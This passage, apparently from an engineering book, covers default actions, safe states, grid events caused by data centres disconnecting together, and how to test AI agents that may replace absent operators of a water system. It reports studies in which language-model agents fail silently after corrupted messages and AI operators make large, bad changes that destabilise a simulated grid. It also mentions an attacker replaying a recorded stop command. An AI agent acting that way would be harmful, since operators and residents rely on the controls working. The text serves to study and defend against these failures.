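A rule that rejects every old message would keep the pumps running in all three cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend freshness checks on messages, which is right for most commands. A 50-minute-old "start pumps" should expire, because somebody may have opened the pump in the meantime. A stop command should not expire in the same way, because ignoring it can do much more harm than obeying it. A person's emergency stop must also work whatever its lease number is. Otherwise, if a controller had taken over the pumps after 04:10, they would reject her message because it carried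 an older number.

Obeying does limited harm here. If the controllers stop the pumps and start opening the link at 05:00, the tank reaches its fire reserve at 05:20 and the link is open at 05:30. The tank then holds 550 m³, which leaves the fire reserve temporarily short by 50 m³, or ten minutes of average demand. If the operator calls back at 05:10 to say she misread the gauge, the controllers can restart the pumps with 650 m³ in the tank.

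The choice is harder if the town has no link, because the tank would be empty at 07:20 and the controllers would have to either leave the town without water or restart a pump that might injure someone. They shouldn't restart a pump that a person has stopped until a person has checked it. The town has more than two hours to get somebody to the station before the tank is empty, and the call list for this case should include the police or the fire brigade, who are on duty at 05:00.

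Including a reason in the message could have avoided most of this difficulty. "Stop pumps, tank about to overflow, valid until 04:30" could safely expire, because the controllers can measure the tank level. "Stop pumps, person at pump 2" should never expire, and only that person or someone who has confirmed that the pump is clear should be able to cancel it. If a message gives no reason, the controllers should treat it as if a person is at the pump.

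An attacker could exploit this caution by recording a real "stop pumps" message and sending it again every night. The operator's phone should therefore sign and number its messages, as the agents do.

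## Default actions and safe states

A *default action* is what a controller is set in advance to do when it lacks information or instructions. Opening the link at 03:30 is an example. Many defaults aim for a *safe state*, a condition of the equipment in which harm is unlikely without further action. A circular saw is in a safe state when it is unplugged. The town's water supply has no safe state that lasts indefinitely, because demand changes, so any fixed pump setting eventually drains or overfills the tank. The town's engineers therefore have to judge each default by how long it stays harmless.

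### Four kinds of default

*Fail-safe* equipment moves to a harmless state when something breaks. On a train with air brakes, compressed air in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and each car applies its brakes with air from its own tank. Some signalling systems similarly brake the train if no valid radio message arrives within a set time. In both cases, nobody has to diagnose the fault first.

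*Fail-secure* equipment stays locked when it loses power. An electric lock on a chemical store may need power to open, so a power cut doesn't let intruders in. The door still needs a mechanical handle on the inside so that anyone in the store can get out.

*Fail-operational* equipment keeps working after a failure, often with less capacity or for a limited time. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how data centres do this with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over instantly when the grid voltage drops. In a common design, batteries power the computers long enough to start a generator if the grid stays down.

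Other equipment *holds the last value*. An ordinary motor-driven valve stays where it is when it loses power, because only the motor can turn it. Many industrial controllers let engineers choose whether an output keeps its last setting or moves to a preset one when communication fails. Holding works well for a short interruption, but the setting becomes less suitable as conditions change.

Protective relays can have either of two opposite defaults when communication fails. The relays at the two ends of a power line often exchange signals to work out whether a short circuit is on their line. In a *permissive* scheme, a relay that detects a fault opens its breaker at once only if the other end signals that it also detects the fault. If the communication link fails, the breaker stays closed until a slower backup timer runs out. In a *blocking* scheme, the relay opens its breaker unless the other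 end signals that the fault lies elsewhere. If the link fails, the relay may disconnect a healthy line. Engineers choose between the schemes based on whether a late or a needless disconnection would do more harm at that location.

The word "closed" also causes confusion, because a closed valve stops water while a closed breaker lets current through. A written default should therefore state the physical result, such as "pumps off", instead of "fail closed".

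| Default | What it could mean at the tank | How long it stays harmless from 1,200 m³ at average demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Switch the pumps off to prevent an overflow | 2 hours |
| Fail-secure | Refuse all commands until an authorised person signs in | 2 hours if the pumps are off, 8 if they are on |
| Fail-operational | Run the pumps by the clock, without a level signal | As long as demand stays near average |
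| Hold the last value | Leave the pumps as they are | 2 hours if they are off, 8 if they are on |

### When "stop and escalate" works

Under the official guidance, an uncertain AI agent should stop and call a person. This works as long as stopping leaves enough time to reach someone, decide and act. At the tank, switching the pumps off with 1,200 m³ leaves enough time if the operator answers the first call. With 650 m³, there is not enough time even if she answers immediately.

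The rule of stopping by default fails more seriously where the service itself protects people. Stopping the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor takes seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full output, and will melt without cooling. A stopped train is usually safe, but not in a burning tunnel. Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco stopped and asked for help, and some blocked fire trucks and ambulances.

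Pumps can keep running after an agent stops giving commands, so they need a default of their own. It should run in the controller beside them and depend on neither the agent nor the radio link, because it has to work when either one fails. Every default should also include calling someone, because a call takes little effort and doesn't commit the equipment to anything.

### The tank without a level signal

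Suppose the radio at the tank fails at 02:00. The last good reading was 1,200 m³ and the pumps still work. The controller at the pumping station can switch them off, leave them on, or run them for 45 minutes in each hour. The pumps deliver 400 m³ an hour when running continuously, so the third option supplies 300 m³ an hour, which matches average demand.

However, demand may differ from the average, and the controller can't detect this without a gauge. The table shows how long the tank stays in its safe range under each choice, if each hour begins with the pumps on.

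| Demand | Pumps off | Pumps always on | Pumps on 45 minutes in each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m³/h | Fire reserve after 4 h | Overflow after 3 h 12 min | Overflow after 5 h 12 min |
| 300 m³/h | Fire reserve after 2 h | Overflow after 8 h | No limit |
| 450 m³/h | Fire reserve after 1 h 20 min | Fire reserve after 12 h | Fire reserve after 4 h |

The pumps' 45-minute cycle is safe for at least four hours at any demand in this range, and it needs only a clock and one pump start an hour. Leaving the pumps on is safe for at least 3 hours and 12 minutes, while switching them off is safe for only 1 hour and 20 minutes. Switching them off is the worst of the three defaults here, although it sounds the most cautious.

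The default should also change with time. At 05:00, after three hours, the tank could hold from 750 to 1,650 m³, and residents will soon wake and use more water. If the controller now runs the pumps continuously, a demand of 450 m³ an hour would draw the tank down to its fire reserve at 08:00 instead of 06:00. However, the tank could overflow at 06:24 if demand stayed at 150 m³ an hour. The town should probably accept that risk, because an overflow wastes water, while a missing fire reserve can lead to deaths.

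This default starts only if the controller detects that it has lost the signal. A stuck gauge that still reports 1,200 m³ wouldn't trigger it, which is one reason to keep the mass-balance check. The cycle also works only if the pumps respond, so the controller has to check the motor current after each start. If a power cut has disabled both the radio and the pumps, only the link can help.

### A suspected chlorine overdose

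Now suppose the level gauge works, but a sensor at the pumping station suggests that the chlorine dosing pump is stuck and adding 20 times the normal dose. The water entering the tank contains 10 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of 0.5. If the water mixes evenly, the tank reaches about 1 milligram per litre after ten minutes of pumping and about 4.9 after two hours.

In this case the controller should stop the dosing and water pumps at once. An hour's shutdown would reduce the town's margin by 300 m³ if the sensor was wrong, but if it was right, each extra minute of pumping adds almost 7 m³ of overdosed water to the supply.

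Stopping the pumps is right only for a while, because the link must start opening when the tank falls to 750 m³, as after any other pump stop. A town without a link faces a harder choice when its tank falls to the fire reserve, because water that is unsafe to drink can still put out a fire. Its managers should decide beforehand whether to restart the pumps at that point and how to warn residents.

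| Fault | Default at first | Default later |
|---|---|---|
| Level signal lost, pumps working | Run the pumps 45 minutes in each hour | After three hours, run them without a break |
| Chlorine overdose suspected | Stop the dosing and the pumps | At 750 m³, start opening the link |
| Supervising agent silent, gauge working | Let the local controller keep the usual levels | The same, for as long as the gauge works |

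The same pumps need three different defaults, and two of them change after a few hours. Defaults should therefore be set according to the fault and how long it lasts, rather than once for each machine. Data centre engineers have proposed something similar for the grid. A slide from a NERC technical conference (2026) suggests that data centres stay connected as much as possible, return quickly after short interruptions, and treat long ones as they always have.

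### How 1,500 megawatts left the grid together

A default that is sensible for one site can cause trouble when hundreds of neighbouring sites use it too. This happened on 10 July 2024 in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres.

According to NERC, a lightning arrester failed at about 7 PM on a 230,000-volt line and short-circuited it. Relays correctly disconnected the line. Automatic equipment then reconnected it several times from both ends, which is normal because many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and the voltage dropped again, to between 25% and 40% of normal.

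| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

During these dips, the data centres' own equipment moved about 1,500 megawatts of load from the grid to backup power. The utility disconnected none of it.

How long the load stayed off the grid depended on the equipment. A UPS with batteries normally returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Another type uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch it back by hand. Some data centres also had a scheme that counts voltage dips and, after a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it. In a presentation for NERC, Bauer (2025) called this "3 strikes you're out".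 At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid together and stayed off for hours.

The counting scheme makes sense for a single building. Several dips in a minute may mean that the grid is about to fail, and the batteries don't last long, so it is prudent to start the generator while they still hold charge. But the scheme also responds to the utility's routine attempts to switch a line back on, and its designers apparently didn't coordinate it with those attempts.

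Losing load is a problem for a grid because generators then produce more than customers use. During a loss of load in July 2024, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which support it. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous, but warned that grids have been planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, not for losses of load on this scale.

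Nothing in the Virginia data centres had failed, unlike at FirstEnergy in 2003, and a more reliable UPS would have disconnected from the grid just as quickly. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services and was writing in a personal capacity, argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that the sites reacted together because companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus. He adds that a data centre would log such an event as a success, which helps explain why the industry was slow to treat it as a problem.

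### A larger repeat in 2026

A second event of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. Part of a conductor pulled loose on a 230,000-volt line at 07:56. The protection worked as designed, and the line again switched back on and off several times.

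The first 2,970 MW of data centre load disconnected from the grid by default at 07:56:33. This raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later the high voltage triggered the defaults of another 1,099 MW, which switched to backup power. The net drop was about 3,800 MW, almost 4% of all the load PJM was serving and slightly less than the sum of the two waves. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres were back on the grid within half an hour.

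As far as the published accounts show, nobody lost power in these events, but the load lost has more than doubled in two years, which is evidence of a growing risk. In PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, complained that the data centres were "disconnecting too early" and compared them with wind and solar plants, whose electronics once had similarly sensitive settings.

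Bernabeu and Savalia agree on the facts, but a safe state for a data centre is not necessarily safe for the grid. Switching to batteries costs the data centre almost nothing, while a crashed row of servers is expensive, so its owner prefers to disconnect from the grid early, and the grid operator has to deal with the consequences. Any default action that passes a problem to another operator needs that operator's agreement, whether it runs the grid or the utility at the other end of the town's water link.

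### Staggering, advance notice and limits

One remedy is to give the units different thresholds. Suppose the owners of the 1,260 MW that left at the third dip had set a quarter of it to move to backup after three dips in a minute, and the other quarters after four, five and six. No minute in July 2024 contained more than four dips, so the grid would have lost 315 MW at the third dip and another 315 MW at the fourth, about five seconds later. The other half would have stayed connected.

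Staggered settings work even when every communication link is down, because engineers choose them beforehand. But the sites with the highest threshold use their batteries more often, so somebody has to assign the settings or pay sites to accept the higher thresholds.

PJM has chosen a common minimum instead. Under PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), data centres of 50 MW or more must stay connected during disturbances, or *ride through* them. They must tolerate a voltage below half of normal for at least a quarter of a second, almost four times as long as the longest dip of July 2024. They may not switch to backup solely because they have counted a certain number of dips. If their equipment needs such a counting scheme, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would just have covered the six of July 2024. After most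 disturbances, a site must return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

A common minimum changes the threshold at which sites disconnect but doesn't stagger their disconnections. If every site with a counting scheme set it to the minimum, they would all disconnect together at the seventh dip. The draft lets transmission line owners set stricter rules, which could create some variation, but it doesn't require any.

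PJM filed its rules with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 16 November 2026 and wants them to take effect on 16 January 2027, with one year for existing sites, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). In the same article, PJM claims that the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC also sent FERC a proposal in November. In August, Wharton expected NERC's first standards to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which were to follow in 2027.

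It is cheaper to tell the grid operator beforehand how data centres will respond to a fault. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asked grid planners to collect the data centres' protection settings, including the voltage and delay at which each site would reconnect. It then asked them to work out which faults could make many sites disconnect at once, and to tell the people who balance the grid how much load that would be. NERC also wants grid operators and data centres to have a direct line of communication. Companies had to report what they were doing, but the actions themselves are not mandatory.

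Planners also need a default for sites that haven't supplied their settings. POWER Magazine reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells planners to assume that such a site disconnects when the voltage is below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and doesn't reconnect during the simulation. This pessimistic assumption gives the owner a reason to send the actual settings.

The last remedy is to limit how much may change at once, which matters as much when loads reconnect as when they disconnect. NERC advises grid operators to agree on how fast large loads may reconnect, because a sudden return disturbs the balance between supply and demand again. This is compatible with PJM's two-second rule if the speed of return depends on how long the interruption lasted. After a dip of a few milliseconds, generators are still producing the power the load was using, so the load should return at once.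 After several hours, generators have reduced their output, so the load should return in steps. PJM has not yet written its rules on reconnection speed.

The town's own default has the same weakness on a small scale. Suppose it has six pumping stations and a radio failure cuts off all their level signals. If every station runs its pumps for the first 45 minutes of each hour, all six draw on the same wells and power line at once, and then none does for 15 minutes. If each station instead starts ten minutes after the previous one, four or five are running at any moment. The delay can be fixed in each controller, so the stations don't have to communicate.

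### Time built into the equipment

A *grace period* is the time equipment stays safe without anyone doing anything. The tank's two hours are an unplanned grace period, but designers can also require one. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, in use in China and the United States, is designed to keep its fuel cool for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside electricity.

The design relies on gravity, natural circulation and stored energy instead of large pumps. Valves open, and water flows onto the fuel from tanks inside the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor. Steam rises, condenses on the cool steel wall and runs back down. Water from a tank above the vessel wets the outside of the wall, and air flowing past carries the heat away. After 72 hours, the fuel gives off less than half a percent of the reactor's full heat output, and staff have had time to bring in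 pumps and refill the upper tank. The 72-hour design figure is based on calculations and tests and has not been confirmed in a real accident.

People are still needed, but how prepared they need to be depends on how much time they have. A crew that must act within ten minutes has to be in the room and already know what is wrong, while a crew with three days can arrive from elsewhere and check its diagnosis before touching anything.

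The town could gain most of a night to respond to a pump failure, without building anything, by filling the tank to 1,800 m³ by 22:00. If the pumps then stopped, a night-time demand of 150 m³ an hour would not bring the tank down to the fire reserve until 06:00, so the operator could sleep through the fault and the town would still have water. A fuller tank leaves less headroom, though, and pumps stuck on would overfill it in 48 minutes, instead of 3 hours and 12 minutes from 1,200 m³. A mechanical float valve that shuts the inlet, or an overflow pipe to a safe drain, would deal with that without any controller.

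### What margins cost and what they replace

Such margins cost money every day but are useful only on rare nights. Suppose another 1,200 m³ of tank capacity costs $600,000 and lasts 50 years. That is $12,000 a year before interest. The extra capacity would extend the two-hour budget to six hours, which is probably enough to reach somebody.

Suppose the town has no link and ten pump faults a year, all at night, and a tank below its fire reserve costs $49,000 on average, as before. If all three people on the call list miss their calls on 0.8% of nights, the expected loss is 10 × 0.008 × $49,000, or $3,920 a year. On these figures the larger tank isn't worth buying, and the utility might do better to spend the money on a second pump or a landline.

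The result depends almost entirely on the 0.8% figure, which leaves out events that cause both a pump fault and a failed call. The tank pays for itself if calls fail in 2.4% of pump faults, and one storm every four years that stops the pumps and takes down the mobile network would be enough to reach that rate. Comparisons like this tend to favour leaving out the margin because its cost is easy to budget and the risk it covers is hard to estimate.

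A margin also replaces quick diagnosis, which is expensive to get in another way. With six hours in hand, the controllers don't have to decide whether the pumps have stopped, the main has burst or a gauge is wrong. They can keep calling people, and "stop and escalate" becomes a sound rule again for many faults. The extra water works even for faults that nobody listed, provided they develop slowly, and it makes no decisions that misleading input could corrupt. An AI agent that makes the same decisions in two hours would need testing, supervision and new checks after every model change. These also cost money, though they rarely appear in the same budget.

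Margins have limits. A larger tank doesn't protect against contaminated water, and water that stands longer loses more of its chlorine. Margins can also shrink unnoticed as demand grows. If the town comes to use 400 m³ an hour, the six hours become four and a half. Some processes, such as clearing a short circuit, can't have a margin long enough for a person to act.

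## Testing unattended operation

Call lists, leases and default actions may be needed on only a few nights in ten years, so a year without trouble proves little about them. The town has to show that they work when a fault occurs and the operator is gone. Engineers call the chance that something fails when it has to act its *probability of failure on demand*.

### Multiplying the layers

Chemical plants use *layers of protection analysis* to estimate the risk of an accident. The analyst starts with how often a dangerous fault occurs and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure. Suppose a fault that could overfill a fuel tank occurs 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to stop it 1 time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100.

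| Operator | Calculation | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always available | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Never available | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Unavailable a quarter of the time | 0.1 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1) × 0.01 | 0.000325 | about 3,100 years |
| Unavailable during half of the faults | 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.01 | 0.00055 | about 1,800 years |

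If the operator is away a quarter of the time, the accident rate more than triples, and about three quarters of the accidents happen while the operator is away. The third row assumes that faults are no more common during these absences. The last row shows what happens if they are more common, for example because storms both cause faults and cut the phone lines.

After a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded at England's Buncefield fuel terminal in December 2005, regulators had fuel sites work through this kind of calculation. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) draws on some 20 years of reviewing such studies for HSE, Britain's safety regulator, and warns that analysts often calculate the risk from one cause and forget to add the others. A fuel tank can overflow because its gauge sticks, the ship sends too much,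 or someone opens the valves to the wrong tank. If staff open the wrong valves once in 200 fills and fill a tank 50 times a year, that mistake alone happens 0.25 times a year.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that followed the explosion, lists other errors that HSE found in early studies. Analysts underestimated how often people make mistakes, counted the benefit of human checks twice, and ignored common-cause failures.

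The second error is easy to make with the town's call list. The calculation for the larger tank assumed that all three people miss their calls on 0.8% of nights. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) reports that a simple analysis normally assumes a human response fails 1 time in 10 and allows no lower rate. With that figure, the expected loss from ten pump faults a year rises from $3,920 to $49,000, about four times the yearly cost of the larger tank. The 1-in-10 rate is deliberately cautious, but using it reverses the earlier result.

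### Whether an AI agent can take the operator's place

Bridges and Clark count a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is independent of the fault and of the other layers, can act in time, is kept in working order, and has been validated by evidence. An operator should normally have at least 20 minutes to act, and an operator who cannot be reached does not count as a layer.

An AI agent can easily be fast enough at any hour, but independence is harder to achieve. Under the fuel storage guidance, an alarm doesn't count as protection against a failed gauge if it relies on the same gauge. The tank agent therefore can't count as a layer of protection against a stuck level gauge that it reads itself, and the pump agent can't count as one against a fault that its own command caused. Bridges and Clark apply a similar rule to people. If one member of a team causes the fault, they normally don't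 count anyone on the team, including the supervisor, as a safeguard, because colleagues trust one another too readily. If the pump agent causes the fault, it seems reasonable to exclude a supervising agent that runs on the same model too.

Even an independent agent could at best replace the operator's tenfold reduction in risk, and the automatic shut-off would have to remain separate. The guidance limits an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction, and applies the same limit to automatic protection that doesn't meet IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. By comparison, a table published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses a failure rate of 1 in 100 for a relief valve.

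The agent may also cause faults. If it handles nine out of ten of the original faults while the operator is away, the accident rate would fall back to 0.0001 a year. But if its own mistakes cause one extra fault every ten years, those faults would add 0.000325 accidents a year, because the agent can't count as a layer of protection against them. The total would be 0.000425, which is worse than having no agent. A test that only measures how well the agent responds to faults would miss the ones it causes, so the town also has to record what the agent does on nights when nothing is wrong.

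This arithmetic leaves out an advantage of human operators. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) points out that people can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. An agent might do this too, but it could also dismiss a real alarm as false. So it should be able to add a warning or trigger the shut-off, but never block the shut-off.

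### How many clean trials it takes

If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than *p*, this chance has to be at most 5%. For small *p* that gives

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

A system that is allowed to fail 1 time in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once during the test, the required number of trials rises to about 4,750.

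IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 both grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For functions that rarely have to act, each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a function's failure probability is below the upper limit of each range.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean trials needed | At one trial a night |
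|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 month |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |

Passing the trials isn't enough to earn a safety integrity level, because the standards also regulate how engineers design, build and maintain the system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an annex to IEC 61508 lists the failure-free demands or hours needed for each level, but that the annex is only informative. It adds that the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluding that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software because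 the testing would take too long. For instance, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Waiting for real faults is also impractical, because at 0.1 faults a year even the 30 trials for SIL 1 would take 300 years. The town therefore has to create its trials artificially. If each simulated trial takes ten minutes, one computer can run 3,000 in three weeks.

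However, the formula holds only if the trials resemble the situations the system will face. Running "the pumps stop at 02:00 with 1,200 m³ in the tank" 3,000 times shows how reliably the agent handles that fault, but almost nothing about how it would handle a burst main or a gauge that drifts slowly. The test set needs a mix of faults, water levels and demands in roughly the proportions that occur in practice, and nobody knows those proportions for faults that have never happened.

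A count of successful trials applies only to the system tested. A new model, a reworded prompt or a new tool may cause failures in cases the old system handled. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the town runs one trial a night, it completes about 90 trials per version. Even if all of them succeed, they show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 30. Some changes are harmless, but an engineer who argues that old results still apply needs evidence for that. The town should at least run a fixed copy of the model, so that the supplier can't change it without notice.

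The small program that opens the link has only 32 input combinations, and testing them all once is enough until someone edits the logic, although the valve still needs regular checks. A high integrity level is therefore much easier to achieve with the fixed program than with the agent.

### What each kind of test can show

| Method | Example at the tank | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
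| Fault injection | Delete part of a status report, or freeze the gauge reading | How the controllers respond to a known fault | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Replay of past incidents | Feed in the sensor data from the last pump failure | Whether the agents would have noticed, and when | What would have happened after they acted differently |
| Simulation | Run a computer model of the tank, pumps and town | Long sequences of actions, and several agents together | Anything the model leaves out |
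| Drill | Stop the pumps while the operator ignores her phone | Whether real phones, valves and people work | Rare combinations, since drills are few |

Replay is a weaker test for language models because they may have learned the outcome of a public incident from their training data. The official report on the August 2003 blackout is public, so an agent that identifies the frozen alarm program in a replay might be recalling the report instead of diagnosing the fault. Replays of the town's own unpublished incidents avoid this problem, although the town may have had only a few.

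*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault-injection study of groups of language-model agents. The agents, which used one DeepSeek and two Qwen models, attempted 100 website, software and office tasks in more than 29,000 runs. The researchers delayed messages between agents, dropped them, removed part of the content or replaced it with wrong or outdated content. A fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of these failed.

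Across all the faults, 20.7% of the failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble. No failure was silent when the final report to the deciding agent never arrived, because the missing message stopped the work or triggered a time limit. When part of the report was missing but the rest was readable, 76.2% of the failures were silent. At the tank, a lost 02:20 report would start a timer, but the same report without the line about the conflicting pump data could pass as complete. An ordinary program should therefore check each report before an agent reads it and reject any that lacks a required field.

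The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the model. When the agents formed a chain, or when a supervisor assigned the work and judged the result, only about 3% of the faulted runs succeeded in either case. When the agents formed a chain but the worker's evidence also went directly to the agent making the decision, 53.0% succeeded. In a matched comparison, switching to this last arrangement turned 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs into successes, while switching models did so for 0.2% to 4.5%.

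The direct link carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so the experiment shows how useful an unaffected path is but not how often a real second path would stay unaffected. When the same fault reached every path, the evidence couldn't be recovered. One run counted as a failure even though its final answer was correct, because the required evidence hadn't arrived, so 80.2% is not the share of wrong answers. This strict scoring is sensible for a controller, since one that guesses correctly about the pumps tonight may guess wrong tomorrow.

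In website administration tasks, the chain and the supervised group of agents succeeded in 34.7% to 75.9% of runs after losing a tool result, because they could often request another. They never succeeded after losing the final report. A controller that can take a fresh reading just before it acts has the same opportunity to recover lost information.

A fault-injection test also has to establish why the agent failed. *SSCBench* (2026) examined 1,191 faulted runs with five agent configurations. It argues that a tester can say an agent relied on a false fact despite contrary evidence only if that evidence was visible before the agent first used the fact. Suppose a tester freezes the level gauge at 1,200 m³ and the agent reports no problem. If the agent had already seen a motor current of zero, it misjudged the evidence. If it never asked for the motor current, the town can fix this by having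 ordinary code always show it that reading.

Software companies also inject faults into systems that are in use, a practice called *chaos engineering*, which grew out of Netflix's tests. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts it to language-model agents with sets of simulated failures. A waterworks can inject some faults into its running system, for example by unplugging the tank's radio on a weekday afternoon while a crew stands by, but it shouldn't test a stuck chlorine pump on the town's drinking water.

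### RAND's simulated power grid

Agents that pass their tests individually may still cause trouble together. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, studies this with a simplified model of a power grid in which some operators generate power and others supply it to consumers. In each round, one randomly chosen operator changes its plan, while some operators are cut off from the network and keep their old plans. An operator usually chooses the option that benefits it most but occasionally chooses a poor one. A single score adds up all the operators' benefits and subtracts a penalty if supply and demand don't match.

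The researchers represented AI as one of four advantages that some operators had over others. Depending on the test, operators with AI could choose from every possible plan while the others could only make small changes, got more turns, lost their connection half as often, or picked the best option more reliably. The researchers tested each advantage separately with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI operators of each type, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

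Only the wider choice of plans caused problems. With few AI operators, the score rose close to its maximum. As their number grew, more runs fell to a much lower score, and hardly any recovered. An AI operator occasionally made a large, bad change, and the operators that could only take small steps couldn't compensate for it. Operators without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct. When the researchers limited the AI operators to small steps too, the grid became stable, although its final score was lower than with a few unrestricted AI operators.

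The simulation contains no learned model, so the result is about operators that have many options and sometimes choose badly. Some runs also collapsed in the baseline version, where every operator could choose any plan. In an article for general readers, RAND says that operators without AI struggled to understand the AI operators' moves, but in the working paper they only had fewer options. The team couldn't fully reproduce the published model it started from, and its version doesn't include overloaded lines or spreading blackouts. The working paper hadn't gone through formal peer review, and the team calls its findings suggestive.

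The mechanism is still worth testing for. The town could simulate all six of its pumping stations together and check whether one agent can make a mistake too large for the others to correct. If it can, a limit on how much each agent may change at once, like the limits on its permissions, would be a better remedy than a more accurate model.

### Drills without the operator, and without the AI

Drills can reveal problems that a simulator won't, such as a link valve that has rusted shut or a duty manager's new phone number. For a drill, the town can stop the pumps at 14:00 with 1,200 m³ in the tank and have the operator ignore her phone. An engineer stands beside the equipment and can end the drill at any time. Observers check that the agents call the right people in the right order, and that the link starts opening at 15:30, when the tank is down to 750 m³. With one drill a month, 30 clean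 drills would take two and a half years and support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10. Drills are therefore better for finding mistakes in the plan than for proving a failure rate.

Bridges and Clark describe a low-cost method that chemical plants in Malaysia, Texas and Canada used to test operators' responses to alarms. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response, which took 10 to 15 minutes. The tests didn't measure whether the operator would have noticed the alarm. They also assumed that an operator was there to take the card, so a test for an unattended site should instead begin with a phone call at 3 AM.

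Testing every operator on every alarm takes roughly 1% of working time in Bridges and Clark's example. With 20 operators and 130 alarms, it requires 2,600 tests a year, which at ten minutes each is about 430 hours, or 22 hours per operator. American nuclear plants have to test their control room operators every year, and one plant spent 60 hours per operator on responses to critical alarms. Under this regime, operators responded correctly within ten minutes at least 90% of the time. The usual figure of 1 failure in 10 therefore depends on regular practice. Bridges and Clark assume that operators will always fail at a response they don't practise often enough.

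Drills that remove the AI are also mainly about practice. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance for companies that run agents on its services, recommends that staff talk through the emergency procedure every quarter and carry it out in a test environment twice a year. It also recommends storing the instructions independently of the agents, with offline copies, so staff can still read them during a failure. The guidance is for business processes, but a pumping station needs a printed copy for the same reason.

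A stricter proposal would require a plant to show that its staff can run it without AI before AI is allowed to control it. The staff would have to bring the plant under stable manual control within, say, 30 minutes and then keep it within its safety limits for 72 hours. The operators on shift would have the authority to switch the AI off under certain conditions, such as corrupted sensor data. The AI would then return in stages, as after a lockout, and regain control only once engineers had found the cause of the failure.

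One objection to testing whether operators can run a plant without AI is that relying on the AI then erodes the skills being tested. Operators who pass on the first day have been running the plant by hand for years. Three years later, some of them have left, and their replacements may never have run it without AI. Studies of automation in aviation and medicine have linked long reliance on it to weaker manual skills. It is unclear how quickly this happens in plants run by AI, so nobody knows how long a successful test stays valid.

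Repeating the test each year would reveal the decline, and having staff run the plant by hand for one shift a month might slow it. Both carry risk. Bridges and Clark cite research which found that about 65% of major accidents at process plants happen during start-up or maintenance on running equipment, and switching to manual control is a similar departure from routine. Staff should therefore practise manual control on a simulator before they try it on the plant.

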